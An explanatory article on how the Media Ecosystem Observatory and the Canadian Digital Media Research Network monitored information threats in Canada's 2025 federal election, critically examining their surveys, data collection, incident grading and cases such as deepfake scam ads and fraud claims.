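# Aengus Bridgman and the Canadian Digital Media Research Network: how they monitor information threats to federal elections

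## Who does the monitoring, and what data they collect

The Media Ecosystem Observatory is a research group, led by McGill University in Montreal and the University of Toronto, that monitors what Canadians see, share and believe about politics, most intensively during elections. Its staff look for attempts to mislead voters, such as fake news articles or covert campaigns by foreign governments, and publish their findings before the election campaign ends. They also measure which platforms people use, whom they trust and who posts the most. The group uses the term "information ecosystem" for the people, platforms and institutions that produce, spread and consume information, and the links between them.

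Aengus Bridgman, a political scientist at McGill's Max Bell School of Public Policy, directs the Observatory, and Taylor Owen, also of McGill, is its principal investigator. According to Bridgman's curriculum vitae (2026), he was the group's digital lead from 2019 to 2022 and then a policy analyst in the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. He became director in 2023.

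### From an election project to a national network

The work goes back to the 2019 federal election. From August to November of that year, the Digital Democracy Project, a joint effort of the Max Bell School and the think tank Public Policy Forum, combined national surveys with an analysis of online posts. In *Lessons in Resilience*, Owen, Loewen and colleagues found no evidence that a coordinated disinformation campaign had made a difference. They also reported that limited data had left large gaps in what researchers could observe. Six years later, the Observatory reached a similar conclusion and complained more strongly about the limited data.

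For the 2021 election, McGill University and the University of Toronto set up the Canadian Election Misinformation Project under Bridgman. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, gave the project $100,000. The project's first memo, in late August, examined the controversy over a misleading video that the Liberal candidate Chrystia Freeland had tweeted. Studies of provincial elections in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia followed, according to the *Election and Referendum Monitoring* page of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the McGill institute that houses the Observatory.

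On 7 June 2023, the Government of Canada (2023) gave details of a much larger investment of $5.5 million, spread over three budget years to 2024-25, to create the Canadian Digital Media Research Network. The money came from the Department of Canadian Heritage's Digital Citizen Initiative, and the Observatory was to administer the Network independently. The news site The Logic tied the grant to Ottawa's plan against foreign interference, which followed reports that the Liberals had failed to deal with attempted meddling by Beijing.

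The monitoring involves three groups that can look like one operation from outside. The Observatory is the core staff, who run the surveys, collect the posts and write most of the reports. The Network is a standing group of research organisations that the Observatory coordinates. The Coalition for Information Ecosystem Resilience is a wider alliance of researchers and civil society groups, formed to share tips and join investigations at tense times such as elections. Membership overlaps considerably. For example, the Digital Democracies Institute at Simon Fraser University and the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions at the University of British Columbia belong to both the Network and the Coalition.

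PEARL, a partner group at the University of Toronto's Munk School, developed the monthly survey. Elizabeth Dubois, who leads another partner, the Pol Comm Tech Lab at the University of Ottawa, co-wrote the Network's 2024 investigation of suspicious accounts that praised a Conservative rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. DisinfoWatch, which tracks foreign disinformation, produced tip sheets for voters in 2025 with another Coalition member, Digital Public Square.

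By 2026, Global Affairs Canada had replaced Canadian Heritage as the Network's funder, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Canadian Digital Media Research Network* page, which lists Owen and Bridgman in the same posts as before. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Press Releases & Statements* page lists Network investigations of a secessionist YouTube network in April 2026 and of a foreign content farm on Facebook in June. The Network planned to monitor the Quebec election and Alberta's referendum on separation that autumn.

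### The 2025 campaign

The fullest account of the method is the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025), which covers the vote of 28 April 2025. It was an unusual campaign to monitor. When Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister in January, the Conservatives under Pierre Poilievre led the polls by more than 20 points. Then Donald Trump's tariffs on Canadian goods, and his talk of making Canada the "51st state", made the United States the main issue, and the Liberals chose Mark Carney, a former central banker, as their new leader.

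Voters were also getting their news differently because Meta had blocked news for Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram since August 2023, in response to the federal Online News Act. In January 2025, a public inquiry into foreign interference published its final report. It found no evidence that interference had seriously affected Canadian institutions, but named information manipulation as the biggest threat to the country's democracy.

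### Surveys

The Observatory has two systematic sources of data, the simpler of which is surveys. Throughout 2024 and into early 2025, it surveyed 1,400 to 1,500 Canadians at the end of each month. During the campaign it switched to a rolling survey, aiming for 200 people a day from 23 March to 27 April, and collected 6,955 usable responses (about 193 a day). From 12 to 14 May, it surveyed 2,078 of the same people again about turnout, satisfaction with democracy and what they had noticed during the campaign.

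The monthly waves provide a baseline, so researchers can compare a worry that appears in April with results from the previous autumn. The daily samples can show the effect of a debate or a scandal. Recontacting respondents shows whether individuals changed their minds, which two separate samples cannot show.

For a random sample and an answer near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error, in percentage points, is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people sampled.

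| Survey | People | Nominal margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One monthly wave | 1,400–1,500 | 2.5–2.6 |
| One campaign day | 200 | 6.9 |
| Whole campaign | 6,955 | 1.2 |
| Recontact in May | 2,078 | 2.1 |

A single day's results are therefore nearly useless. A change between two days has to reach about 10 points to exceed what chance alone would explain, and the margins of error are wider still when the sample is split by party, as it is in much of the election report. If a third of one day's respondents were Conservatives, the margin for that group would be about 12 points. The monthly waves are more precise. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *November 2024* (2024) reported that concern about American influence had risen by 7% and concern about misinformation had fallen by 5%. If those figures are percentage points, both changes exceed the roughly 3.6 points that chance alone would explain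 between two such waves, though the second does not exceed it by much.

Even these margins are only a guide, because the formula assumes that every Canadian had a known chance of selection. The Observatory used an online sample from the polling firm Leger, filled by quotas for age, gender and region and then weighted on the same three traits. This makes the sample resemble the country on those traits, but it can't correct for other differences between people who answer online surveys and people who don't. If respondents spend more time online or follow politics more closely than other Canadians, the results will be biased on the habits the Observatory wants to measure. The recontact sample is more selective still, since it includes only 30% of the campaign respondents. Before weighting, 15% of that group were under 30, against a target of 20%.

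Comparisons with 2021 need similar care, because a different firm, Dynata, ran the survey that year. The share of Canadians who believed that the United States had interfered in the election rose from 17% to 49%, an increase far too large for the change of firm to explain. The rise for China, from 21% to 28%, is less certain to reflect a real change in belief.

In the survey, about half of Canadians said they were comfortable expressing political views at work or school, but only a little over a third said they were comfortable posting them online. The political posts in the other data source therefore come disproportionately from this minority.

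### Posts from influential accounts

The second source is digital trace data, meaning posts and their counts of likes, shares and comments. The Observatory collects this data from a seed list of influential people and organisations rather than trying to sample everything Canadians post.

*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (Pehlivan, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how accounts get onto the list. Politicians come from the official rosters of the House of Commons and the provincial legislatures, and for the 2025 election the team added the registered candidates. News outlets come from a database called Media Cloud, after a manual check that each one still operates in Canada. Influencers have no roster, so the team searched for them and required mostly political content, at least two followers for every account followed, and at least 10,000 followers on TikTok or X, or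 5,000 on the other main platforms. The list also includes government departments, charities and unions, as well as some foreign accounts, which the team tracks separately. The team removes anyone who has not been active on any platform in the past 12 months.

Between 23 February and 28 May 2025, the Observatory followed 4,009 Canadian entities on X, Instagram, TikTok, Bluesky, YouTube and Telegram, and gathered 1.52 million posts. Bluesky and YouTube offer official channels for retrieving data. For X, TikTok and Instagram, the team relied on scrapers, programs that copy public posts and can fail whenever a platform changes its site. Engagement figures arrived up to three days late, which made it much harder to catch a false story on the day it spread. Partly for this reason, staff also browse the platforms by hand and take tips from the public.

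The team has collected 1.52 million posts, too many to read, so it finds those on a given theme in two steps. For foreign interference, a program first searches, in English and French, for a word such as "election" or "Canada" within 25 words of another such as "meddling", "hacked" or "propaganda". This search is deliberately broad and returns many irrelevant posts. The team then uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to check whether each post really concerns interference in the Canadian election and to identify any country or body the author blames. For election fraud, Claude separates posts that allege fraud or cast doubt on the result from posts that merely discuss the subject.

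Of about 1.2 million relevant posts, both filtering steps left 3,524 that discussed foreign interference, or roughly 3 in every 1,000. China was by far the most often blamed in these posts, followed by India and then the United States, whereas survey respondents had put the United States first. The rankings can differ because the survey measures what the public fears and the seed list captures what prominent accounts choose to discuss, so either source alone would have given a lopsided picture of the campaign.

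The weakest part of the monitoring is how staff check the model's work. They reviewed 50 posts for each theme and judged the model proficient, but the Observatory's report gives no error rate. With a sample that small, the true error rate could have been as high as 6% even if the reviewers had found no mistakes. If they had found five, it could have been anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Checking posts that the model accepted also wouldn't reveal what the keywords had missed. The crawlers save text and links but no video or audio, so a claim spoken aloud on YouTube is counted only if the title or description repeats it. YouTube drew 47% of the engagement with the fraud claims that the team found. The Observatory's counts are best read as minimums, which is how it describes its fraud figure.

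### Were influencers the loudest voices?

The election report's first finding is that influencers "are now the loudest voices in the online political information environment." It supports this with a count of posts, of which 47% came from influencers, 28% from news outlets and 18% from politicians.

Those shares depend heavily on X, where influencers published 89% of their posts, news outlets 87% and politicians 69%. These percentages imply that influencers published roughly 80,000 posts on the other five platforms combined and politicians 85,000, close enough that rounding could reverse the order. Influencers therefore had no clear lead in volume outside X. Only a minority of Canadians use X, and in the Observatory's own survey, supporters of the main parties used it less than Facebook, YouTube or Instagram.

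The count also depends on who is on the list. A politician qualifies by holding or seeking office, however rarely they post, while an influencer must already have a following and post mostly about politics. The number of influencers has no natural limit, so a more thorough search would find more of them and raise their share. *Power shift* (Pehlivan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines political influencers as "people or groups", and one of the top names in the 2025 data is Canada Proud, which the election report places in a set of mostly right-wing figures and groups. Narcity and Now Toronto, which mix news with entertainment, count as news outlets. Someone could reasonably draw these lines elsewhere and get different percentages.

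Engagement is a better measure of loudness than the number of posts, since a post that nobody reacts to isn't loud. The claim about influencers holds up well by this measure, and is arguably stronger. *Power shift* reports that in the 2024 British Columbia election, news outlets posted the most, but influencers drew 63.9% of all engagement. A Media Ecosystem Observatory release on the same brief, which covers more than nine million posts from January 2024 to July 2025, puts influencers ahead of media outlets and politicians combined.

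The brief doesn't establish how many people influencers reached. A small group of enthusiasts can produce many likes, and the radio station CJME pointed out that the brief made no comparison with websites or traditional media, where news organisations have most of their audience. News outlets were also at a disadvantage because Meta's block kept them off Instagram. In *Like it or Not*, Davla, Ross and colleagues (2025) found that CBC, CTV and Global News had maintained their total engagement by moving to TikTok, while engagement with smaller local outlets fell to less than half its previous level. Engagement also doesn't measure trust, and only 20% to 34% of party supporters, depending on the party, said they trusted social media or podcasts for political information, whereas 84% of Liberals and 48% of Conservatives said they trusted national news outlets.

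The election report also claims that influencers carry ideas between political camps that otherwise interact little. To test this, the team took posts from a 12-hour window, converted each into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked any two that were nearly identical. Posts from each party clustered together, and influencers' posts sat between the clusters. This pattern offers some support for the claim, but the links show only that two accounts published much the same thing within 12 hours, not who took it from whom or whether anyone in one camp read the other's version.

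### The missing platform

Facebook is absent from all of these counts. Party supporters used Facebook and YouTube more than any other platforms, both in general and for politics, and Bridgman told *The Guardian* during the campaign that more than half of Canadians still relied on Facebook for political information. In the data paper, 86.5% of the politicians on the seed list have a Facebook account, a higher share than on any other platform.

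The gap arose because Meta shut down CrowdTangle, the research tool that supplied the Observatory's Facebook and Instagram data until 14 August 2024. (A note in the election report puts the closure in 2023, apparently by mistake.) The team built a replacement scraper for Instagram, but Facebook proved harder, and collection there stopped. Meta offers a successor, the Meta Content Library, but researchers must work with its data inside Meta's secure environment. Pehlivan and colleagues found this incompatible with a system that pools posts from every platform for joint analysis. TikTok poses a similar problem because its official research service was not open to Canadian researchers at the time of the election. According to the Observatory's report, access to platform data in Canada is at its lowest point in at least a decade.

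The Observatory was already collecting Facebook data when Meta blocked news in 2023, so it could measure the effect directly in an earlier study. Engagement fell by about 64% for national outlets' pages and 85% for local outlets' pages, and nearly half of the local outlets stopped posting within four months. Users in political groups avoided the block by posting screenshots of articles. In the spring of 2025, the team no longer had comparable data from Facebook. It had to rely on what staff saw when they browsed the site through research profiles, and on a public tipline, where more than 60% of the reports concerned Facebook.

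## How a suspicious post becomes a public incident report

During the 2025 campaign, staff took the suspicious material they found through five stages: monitor and detect, declare, activate, investigate, and debrief. The scheme borrows from emergency management. In *Monitoring & responding to information ecosystem incidents*, Phillips and Chan (2025), who both work at the Observatory, describe its design and its use in the election.

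### Detection

The research profiles, which the Observatory calls avatars, are invented Canadians with accounts on real platforms. For the election, the team created 39 of them, each with an age, region, occupation, political leaning and set of interests. Together they had 89 accounts on 10 platforms, including Facebook, X and the Chinese services WeChat and RedNote. Eleven research assistants, mostly students at McGill and the University of British Columbia, ran three to five avatars each on a dedicated phone. They spent about two weeks following pages and liking posts about politics and other interests, such as hockey memes and fashion, until each feed resembled what such a person might see.

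After that, the assistants went through the feeds every day. They asked whether anything suspicious could disrupt the information ecosystem and whether it put the election at risk, and reported whatever met that threshold. Unlike the crawlers, avatars can reveal what a platform shows a retired Facebook user or a student on TikTok.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory acknowledges several problems with the avatars. Platforms, particularly Facebook and Instagram, flagged, suspended or removed some accounts, so the assistants had to rebuild them and retrain their feeds. Feeds on X drifted towards right-wing content however the assistants had set them up. Staff sometimes used an avatar to investigate a case, which changed what the platform later showed that account.

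The drift on X may simply be what a new Canadian user would experience, or it may result from how the assistants used their accounts.

The set of avatars also had gaps. Only two were 65 or older, and the team couldn't recruit a Ukrainian speaker. The one Jewish avatar was less active than the others, which the Observatory thinks helps explain why its staff saw so much more pro-Palestinian than pro-Israeli content. Staff can spot a story in the feed of a single profile that represents a whole community, but they can't use that feed to estimate how common the story is.

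The public tipline, an online form, received a little over 238 submissions. Many described real deceptions, while others complained about media bias or politicians the sender disliked. Analysts scored each tip on the credibility of its source, the potential harm, the quality of the evidence and how well it matched known false narratives, so they could read the most promising first.

Staff recorded their own finds in an internal log called Story Chaser, which preserved posts in case their authors deleted them. It held more than 300 entries tied to 35 cases. X was the most common platform in the log, while most tips from the public concerned Facebook. People presumably reported what they saw on the platforms they used most, and staff logged what they could find with their tools, so neither count measures where false claims were most common.

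Each morning, the incident team sent all staff a situation report. It listed new and continuing cases, the level of each, where the tip had come from and who was responsible for it.

### Grading a case

At the declaration stage, the team grades a case on four criteria.

| Criterion | Level 1 (minor) | Level 2 (moderate) | Level 3 (major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Slow, within a local or niche community | Noticeable engagement on one or two platforms, some attention from media and influencers | Rapid or viral on several platforms, major attention |
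| Complexity | One simple misleading claim | Partial truths mixed with falsehoods | Sophisticated, coordinated claims that overlap |
| Potential harm | Minor risk | Moderate public concern or confusion, perhaps significant risk to some groups | Could undermine the election, incite violence or severely destabilise trust |
| Response needed | An explanation is enough | A team from several disciplines | Large-scale mobilisation at once |

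Level 0, below these, is for potential incidents. The case looks suspicious, but staff lack evidence of a significant effect, so they archive it or keep watching. At level 1, they share background material without forming a team. According to Phillips and Chan, a moderate case requires a team of three or four people and a major one requires five to seven. During the campaign, staff reconsidered the level of each potential incident every 24 hours.

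The table works well when all four criteria give the same rating. But a single crude falsehood that goes viral would be major for spread and minor for complexity. The Observatory's election report gives no rule for such a case, and Phillips and Chan write only that declarations are made "on a case-by-case basis". Staff could go by the worst score, the average or their general impression.

Other organisations haven't solved this either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact accepts in its *Framework for Information Incidents* that judging severity is partly subjective, and offers its criteria as a shared basis for discussion. A formula wouldn't remove the need for judgement, but if the Observatory published a score and a reason for each criterion, instead of a short general justification, outsiders could at least see where they disagreed.

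The fourth criterion is also circular, because the response a case needs helps to set its level, and the level then determines the response. If staff expect to handle a case by posting a short explanation, that expectation lowers its level, whatever effect the case is having on voters.

### Deciding whether to respond

A high grade doesn't automatically lead to an investigation. The team also considers whether a response would cause legal trouble, damage its reputation or provoke attacks on its systems. It asks whether researchers might face harassment, and whether it has enough people and tools to do the work properly. Finally, it weighs the likely benefit against the risk that a public notice about an obscure falsehood can expose more people to it.

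The election report presents these conditions as factors to weigh, but Phillips and Chan require every one to be met, including little or no risk to researchers. Taken literally, their rule would exempt from investigation anyone powerful or litigious enough to put researchers at risk. The team therefore investigates in public only the cases it judged both serious and safe enough to pursue, which may leave out some of the worst ones.

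### Investigation and publication

Once the team decides to respond, it asks members of the Coalition to join within 24 hours. An "incident commander" leads the work, and the choice of specialists depends on the case. For the fake news advertisements on Facebook, the team brought in people who knew generative AI and people who knew how to collect Facebook data. The group divides the case into research questions, and each member takes at least one.

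The team first informs the public through an incident notification, which describes the case and its background, explains why it matters, lists the questions the team will investigate and names experts journalists can call. The team then publishes incident updates, each addressing one or more of those questions, such as who is behind a campaign, how far it has spread or whether people can tell it is fake. The team aims to release the first findings 48 to 72 hours after activation.

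When interest in the case fades or there is nothing more to learn, the team closes it with a debrief that brings together its updates on the case and covers the incident's origin, tactics, impact and lessons. Separate weekly updates covered the whole campaign and included the work of partner groups. McGill University's *Taylor Owen on Canadians’ Vulnerability to Election Disinformation* (2025) summarises an April 2025 interview in which Owen discussed the weekly data on election disinformation that the Network was publishing.

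The Observatory says that it often put speed ahead of depth and that many new assistants started work with little preparation. Phillips and Chan concede that research done this quickly is more likely than usual to be inaccurate.

### What changed from 2024

The procedure was much slower a few months earlier. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Information Incident Response Protocol* (September 2024) has six steps, with planning and public notification as separate steps. It allows up to three business days for the notification, one to four weeks for updates and two to five weeks for the debrief. The 2025 campaign lasted just over five weeks, so on that timetable a case from the second half might have produced only a notification before the vote.

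The Network had already used this approach to investigate the suspicious accounts that praised the Kirkland Lake rally. It had also investigated Tenet Media, a company founded by two Canadians that secretly took money from the Russian state broadcaster RT and promoted pro-Kremlin material through influencers.

The older protocol has seven criteria: speed, engagement, scale, scope, complexity, the effort needed to intervene and the potential to learn from the case. It has no levels, although according to a note, a classification table was in development. The 2025 version combines most of these criteria into four and drops learning potential, a criterion that could have justified investigating a small case as practice for a larger one.

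The review process also changed, probably for the worse. Under the 2024 protocol, a panel of experts who had not worked on an update had one working day to comment on it. In the election version, the other members of the response team reviewed each update in two rounds. People who have planned an investigation together are less likely to notice a mistake in its assumptions.

The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Proposal for an Information Incident Research Approach* (2024), an even earlier draft presented to the Privy Council Office in February, gave an attempt at foreign interference during an election and Meta's decision to block news as examples of a major incident. In 2025, an attempt was no longer enough for that rating, and staff graded the alleged Chinese operation on WeChat as minor.

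### The 2025 tally

The Observatory counted 35 cases during the campaign, of which 12 were minor, 2 moderate and none major. That leaves 21 potential incidents, which matches one part of the election report, but another part gives 14. The 14 doesn't look like a simple misprint, because the same passage describes seven cases of possible misinformation as half of the group. The total should be 28 if 14 is right, while the report leaves seven cases out of its description if 21 is right.

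Seven of the 12 minor incidents involved suspected foreign influence. In one, an anonymous American company used the freelance site Upwork to offer US$300 to right-wing young Canadians for an easy task that it barely described. Staff never found out the purpose, and Upwork had removed the listing by 5 April. In another, someone had turned dormant Facebook groups into groups calling for Canada to join the United States. The team closed that case after finding that most of the activity came from within Canada and that nothing tied the groups to a wider network.

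One domestic case suggests that staff don't grade an incident by its highest score on any single criterion. Two Liberal staffers had planted buttons at a Conservative gathering to misrepresent the views of Conservative supporters. Posts on X about the affair drew more than 5 million views in five days, far beyond the "slow spread" of a minor incident. But over 80% of the links people shared led to trusted news sources, and the team found no artificial amplification. It kept the case at level 1.

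The two moderate incidents were the fake news advertisements and a surge of claims that the election was fraudulent.

### The surge of fraud claims

Before the campaign, the Observatory named election security as one of the three main threats to watch, because fraud claims had circulated in the 2021 federal election and in British Columbia in 2024. In 2025, it identified seven main claims. Some concerned ineligible voters, mishandled ballots or fake opinion polls. Another was that voters should bring a pen because staff of Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, would erase pencil marks. Conservative supporters called for a victory "too big to rig". After the vote, attention turned to the very long ballot in Poilievre's riding, where he lost his seat, and to a recount in Terrebonne, Quebec, that the Liberals won by one vote.

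The team found 1,533 posts from accounts on the seed list that made fraud claims, about 1 in 800 of the relevant posts it had collected. The posts received more than 500,000 likes (the election report gives about 523,000 in one place and 538,390 in another). Influencers wrote 90% of the posts, and five of them, all right-wing, drew 59% of the engagement. Politicians drew only 1%, and nearly all of their posts came from candidates of the small People's Party.

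In the May survey, 28% of Canadians said they had heard the claim that the election was rigged. The Observatory treats this as exposure to the claim, but someone who had only read a news story debunking it would also have answered yes.

The four criteria give a mixed result for this case:

- **Spread** falls between levels 2 and 3. YouTube and X together drew 92% of the likes, which fits "one or two platforms", but the number of people who had heard the claims suggests something closer to viral.
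- **Complexity** fits level 2. Several claims attached a falsehood to a fact, since polling stations do provide pencils and the ballot in Poilievre's riding did list 91 candidates. The claims overlapped, as they would at level 3, but the Observatory found no single source behind them.
- **Potential harm** points to level 3, which covers anything that could undermine the election. The Observatory itself cited the potential effect on trust in electoral institutions.
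- **Response needed** fits level 2, since analysts had to combine survey results, collected posts and avatar feeds, but no mass mobilisation followed.

Level 2 is a reasonable grade, but a team that went by the most serious criterion would have declared a major incident, the only one of the election. Staff also can't have relied on the published justification during the campaign, because it cites the survey figure from two weeks after the vote and a count of likes that runs to 28 May.

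Whether the surge was an incident depends on which of the Observatory's two definitions applies. Its glossary defines an incident as a "coordinated or deliberate effort" to manipulate opinion, distort facts or sow confusion, while its methodology defines one as a disruption that significantly affects the flow or integrity of information, whether or not anyone intended it. The Network has used the methodology's wording since the February 2024 proposal.

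The fraud claims fit the wording about disruption better, because the Observatory accepts that many people spread them out of sincere worry. Several minor cases fit only the wording about intent. In one, a cluster of new RedNote accounts posted pro-Conservative material that mostly got a few likes, too little engagement to count as a significant disruption. The total of 35 therefore includes both failed attempts at manipulation and real disruptions that perhaps nobody planned.

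### Did the claims reduce trust?

The Observatory's evidence of harm is a fall in trust in Elections Canada among Conservative supporters, from 64% before the election to 61% after it. (One passage describes a drop from 54% to 61%, an obvious misprint.) The election report doesn't give the number of Conservatives who answered. If they made up a third of each sample, there were about 2,300 before the vote and 690 after it. Chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 4 points between two separate samples of those sizes, so it could explain the 3-point fall.

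The May respondents had all taken the earlier survey, so comparing each person's two answers would be a more sensitive test. Among 690 people, a net fall of 3 points is about 21 people. That fall would be larger than chance would likely produce only if fewer than about 115 of them, or one in six, had changed their answer in either direction. The Observatory has the data to check this, but the election report gives only the overall percentages.

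Even a real fall might have had another cause. Trust among Liberals rose from 89% to 94% over the same period, too large a rise to attribute to chance on similar assumptions. Supporters of the winning side may have become more trusting, and supporters of the losing side less. The Observatory points out that Conservative avatars saw the most fraud claims, but that can't separate the effect of the claims from the effect of losing. In its detailed analysis, the Observatory writes cautiously that the claims "may have selectively eroded confidence" among Conservatives, but it goes further than the data allow when it writes in the summary that such claims "are undermining public trust".

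### What voters learned before the vote

The procedure ran much as intended for the fake news advertisements. Staff raised the case from minor to moderate as the advertisements multiplied and became more political, and published the first update within three days. The Express Tribune's *Fake political social media content spikes in Canada ahead of elections* (2025) covered an Observatory report on such content, published on 18 April, ten days before the vote.

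Voters heard less about the fraud claims. On 25 April, CP24's *Misleading fraud claims threaten trust in Canada’s election* (2025) reported the Network's warning that posts questioning the election's integrity were increasing, and its finding that trust in the process was high. The Observatory left full findings out of its regular incident updates because the case became prominent so late. A detailed account appeared in the last weekly update, dated 1 May, and the complete analysis in October. The posts peaked on 29 April, the day after the election, so even a team that met the 72-hour target could not have described the peak before people voted.

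## Generative AI as one threat among several

None of the four grading criteria concerns how content was made. A forged photograph should get the same grade whether it was made with an AI image generator or ordinary editing software, if its reach and potential harm are the same. In its overall assessment of the 2025 election, the Media Ecosystem Observatory considered four dimensions of election integrity: generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request), foreign influence, misinformation, and bots or other inauthentic accounts.

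These dimensions overlap, because AI is a tool that foreign governments, fraudsters and jokers can all use. Staff gave the fake news advertisements four tags: generative AI, disinformation, foreign influence and foreign interference. Of the 14 incidents they graded minor or moderate, eight had a foreign influence tag and four had a generative AI tag. A fifth incident involved X accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, but the team filed it under bots.

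### Advertisements posing as news

The most serious AI case was a wave of paid posts, mostly on Facebook, that imitated CBC, CTV, the *Toronto Star* and other news outlets. The ads typically claimed that a party leader had kept an investment platform secret and that the public had just found out. Some used deepfakes, AI-made footage of real people doing or saying things they never did, to show Carney promoting the platform. Others showed party leaders injured or under arrest for revealing the secret. The ads linked to fake articles, some with paragraphs copied from real journalism, that promoted fraudulent cryptocurrency investments.

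The scammers drew on current news, using Trump's tariffs at the start of the campaign, the leaders' debate in mid-April and later the election result. Most of the text flattered the Liberals, and some of it called Carney "Canada's next PM", which led commenters to point out that nobody had voted yet. The Observatory concluded that the main aim was to steal money.

It couldn't identify the people responsible. In the last week of the campaign, none of the pages still online appeared to be in Canada, and most were in the United States, Vietnam and Ukraine. The scammers had also hacked existing pages, including those of a former American state legislator and a Spanish sticker company. Their websites showed the fake article only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses, which would have hidden the fraud from a moderator checking the link from another country.

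During the campaign, *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, reported more than 40 Facebook pages running such advertisements. The count reached 100 by the end of the campaign, and the team found more than a hundred others in the following month. Part of that growth may reflect more searching. The most popular advertisement drew over 6,000 reactions, comments and shares, and the Observatory used that figure to estimate that more than 100,000 Canadians had seen it. Total exposure is unknown because most of the advertisements never appeared in Meta's public archive, the Ad Library.

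Meta took down many of the pages, but more than a third of those the team identified were still up when the campaign ended. New pages posted identical advertisements the day after a removal. Since January 2025, Meta had required political advertisers to declare digitally created or altered media, so that it could label them. That rule depends on advertisers being honest, and scammers impersonating the CBC have a strong incentive not to declare their fakes. The Observatory recommends that platforms verify the identity of anyone whose advertisements refer to politics or news organisations. This would be a better safeguard because it would also catch fakes made without AI.

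The case was graded level 2 for its scale, divisive content and sophistication. Staff cited the deepfakes as evidence of sophistication, so the technology influenced the grade indirectly.

### How many people were fooled?

In the Observatory's survey, 24% of respondents said that in the past month they had come across a post or page falsely presenting itself as a legitimate news source. Of those, 58% said they had recognised it as fake immediately and 42% said they had realised later. As shares of everyone surveyed, the answers look like this:

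| Answer | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Saw imitation news and recognised it at once | 14% |
| Saw it and realised only later | 10% |
| Did not see any | 52% |
| Unsure | 24% |

About one Canadian in ten was fooled for a time and then found out. The survey can't count people who never found out, because it covers only news that respondents know to be fake. Someone who still believes that a deepfake of Carney was a CBC report would truthfully answer that they had seen no imitations. The Observatory acknowledges this problem and suspects that some of the unsure group had been deceived, but people who were fully convinced would be among the 52% who reported seeing none.

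It nevertheless concludes that most Canadians seemed able to recognise the content as fake. The survey doesn't support that, because the 58% who recognised it immediately are a majority only of those who eventually recognised it.

The team also analysed 770 comments on the advertisements, about three-quarters of which called them fake. This evidence has a similar gap, because people who believed the offer could click through and invest without commenting. Most of the remaining 190 or so comments criticised Carney or the CBC, and some of the commenters may have believed the advertisement. A better test would be to show a sample of Canadians a mixture of real and fake articles and ask which ones they believed.

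### The Carney–Epstein claims

A false story that Carney had ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein reached far more people than any single advertisement the team found. Posts about it received over 19 million views on X, and a heckler raised it at a Carney rally on 29 March. Some posts included AI-generated images, such as one of Carney in a pool with Epstein. Others used real photographs of Carney with Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's former partner and a convicted sex trafficker, at a 2013 music festival.

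The Observatory looked for signs that bots or a coordinated campaign had driven the story, such as accounts that shared the same links, replied to the same people or posted at implausible rates, and accounts that X had since suspended. It found 41 accounts with closely matching links, 163 suspended accounts and 171 that averaged at least 175 posts, replies or reposts a day. Three more had posted about Carney and Epstein over 90 times in one day. These accounts mostly replied to politicians, news outlets and popular influencers, apparently to draw readers to existing posts about the story.

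The suspicious accounts drew 0.73% of the story's views on X, or about 140,000 of the 19 million. Popular right-wing influencers did most of the spreading. The figure might understate the spammers' role, because one account made almost half of the posts before 10 March, when few people had heard the story. If an influencer picked it up from those replies, the views would count as the influencer's. But the team also assumed that every suspended account was inauthentic, which probably makes the suspicious group too large.

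AI's contribution is even harder to isolate, because the 19 million views cover the whole story, including posts without generated images. The suspicious network's most-shared links led to one post claiming that Carney was in Epstein's contacts and another with the real festival photographs. The rumour could probably have spread without AI images.

Like the planted buttons case, this one stayed at level 1 despite going viral. Staff kept it there because the suspicious accounts received little engagement. In effect, they graded the reach of the covert manipulation rather than that of the falsehood, so the level is a poor guide to how many voters encountered a false claim.

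### Faceless accounts and false fortunes

The Observatory and the Pol Comm Tech Lab analysed nearly 700 TikTok accounts that posted often about the election but didn't belong to established political figures or organisations. About 30% of them were faceless or published mainly AI-generated content, often memes with music or a synthetic voice. Their posts were generally more negative and repetitive than those of other accounts, and more likely to contain false claims.

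The 30% figure combines two traits, so it doesn't measure AI use. Real people seem to run many of the faceless accounts, and a person can hide their face without using AI. The Observatory thinks anonymity matters because it protects an account owner's reputation when a post turns out to be false.

The election report's summary describes "widespread use" of deepfakes and other AI fakes, but its section on TikTok says convincing deepfakes were rare. Both can be true if most of the material was satire or crude fraud, as the Observatory describes it elsewhere.

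Another case is not among the 14 graded incidents, although AI was arguably more important to it than to the Epstein story. Websites in Canada published AI-generated articles with invented figures for the party leaders' wealth, including a claim that Poilievre had $25 million in assets. By March, the *Times of India* and the *Hindustan Times* had republished such figures. Canadian journalists published corrections, but chatbots kept repeating the false numbers. Readers could therefore have found the same false figure on a website, in a well-known newspaper and in a chatbot's answer, and mistaken these for three independent sources.

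### Public worry and the "warning stage"

Before the election, 84% of Canadians said they were at least moderately concerned about AI-generated content misleading the public, and 81% said so afterwards. Concern was similar across parties and slightly higher than concern about misinformation in general. Yet only 34% believed they had come across any election misinformation, AI-generated or not. Most of the worry must therefore have come from something other than fakes people had noticed, perhaps news coverage or general distrust of the technology.

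The Observatory found little immediate effect on the election. During the campaign, which he called the most "dystopian" the country had seen, Bridgman said in CHCH's *'It feels dystopian:' AI-generated content about election flooded online news void* that "we don't have any evidence yet that Canadians are being manipulated". He added that it could still happen.

The election report goes further in its summary, which places Canada in the "warning stage" of a development that "could be catastrophic for public opinion, truth, and trust in future elections". The detailed findings repeat the phrase "warning stage" but omit the claim that the development could be catastrophic.

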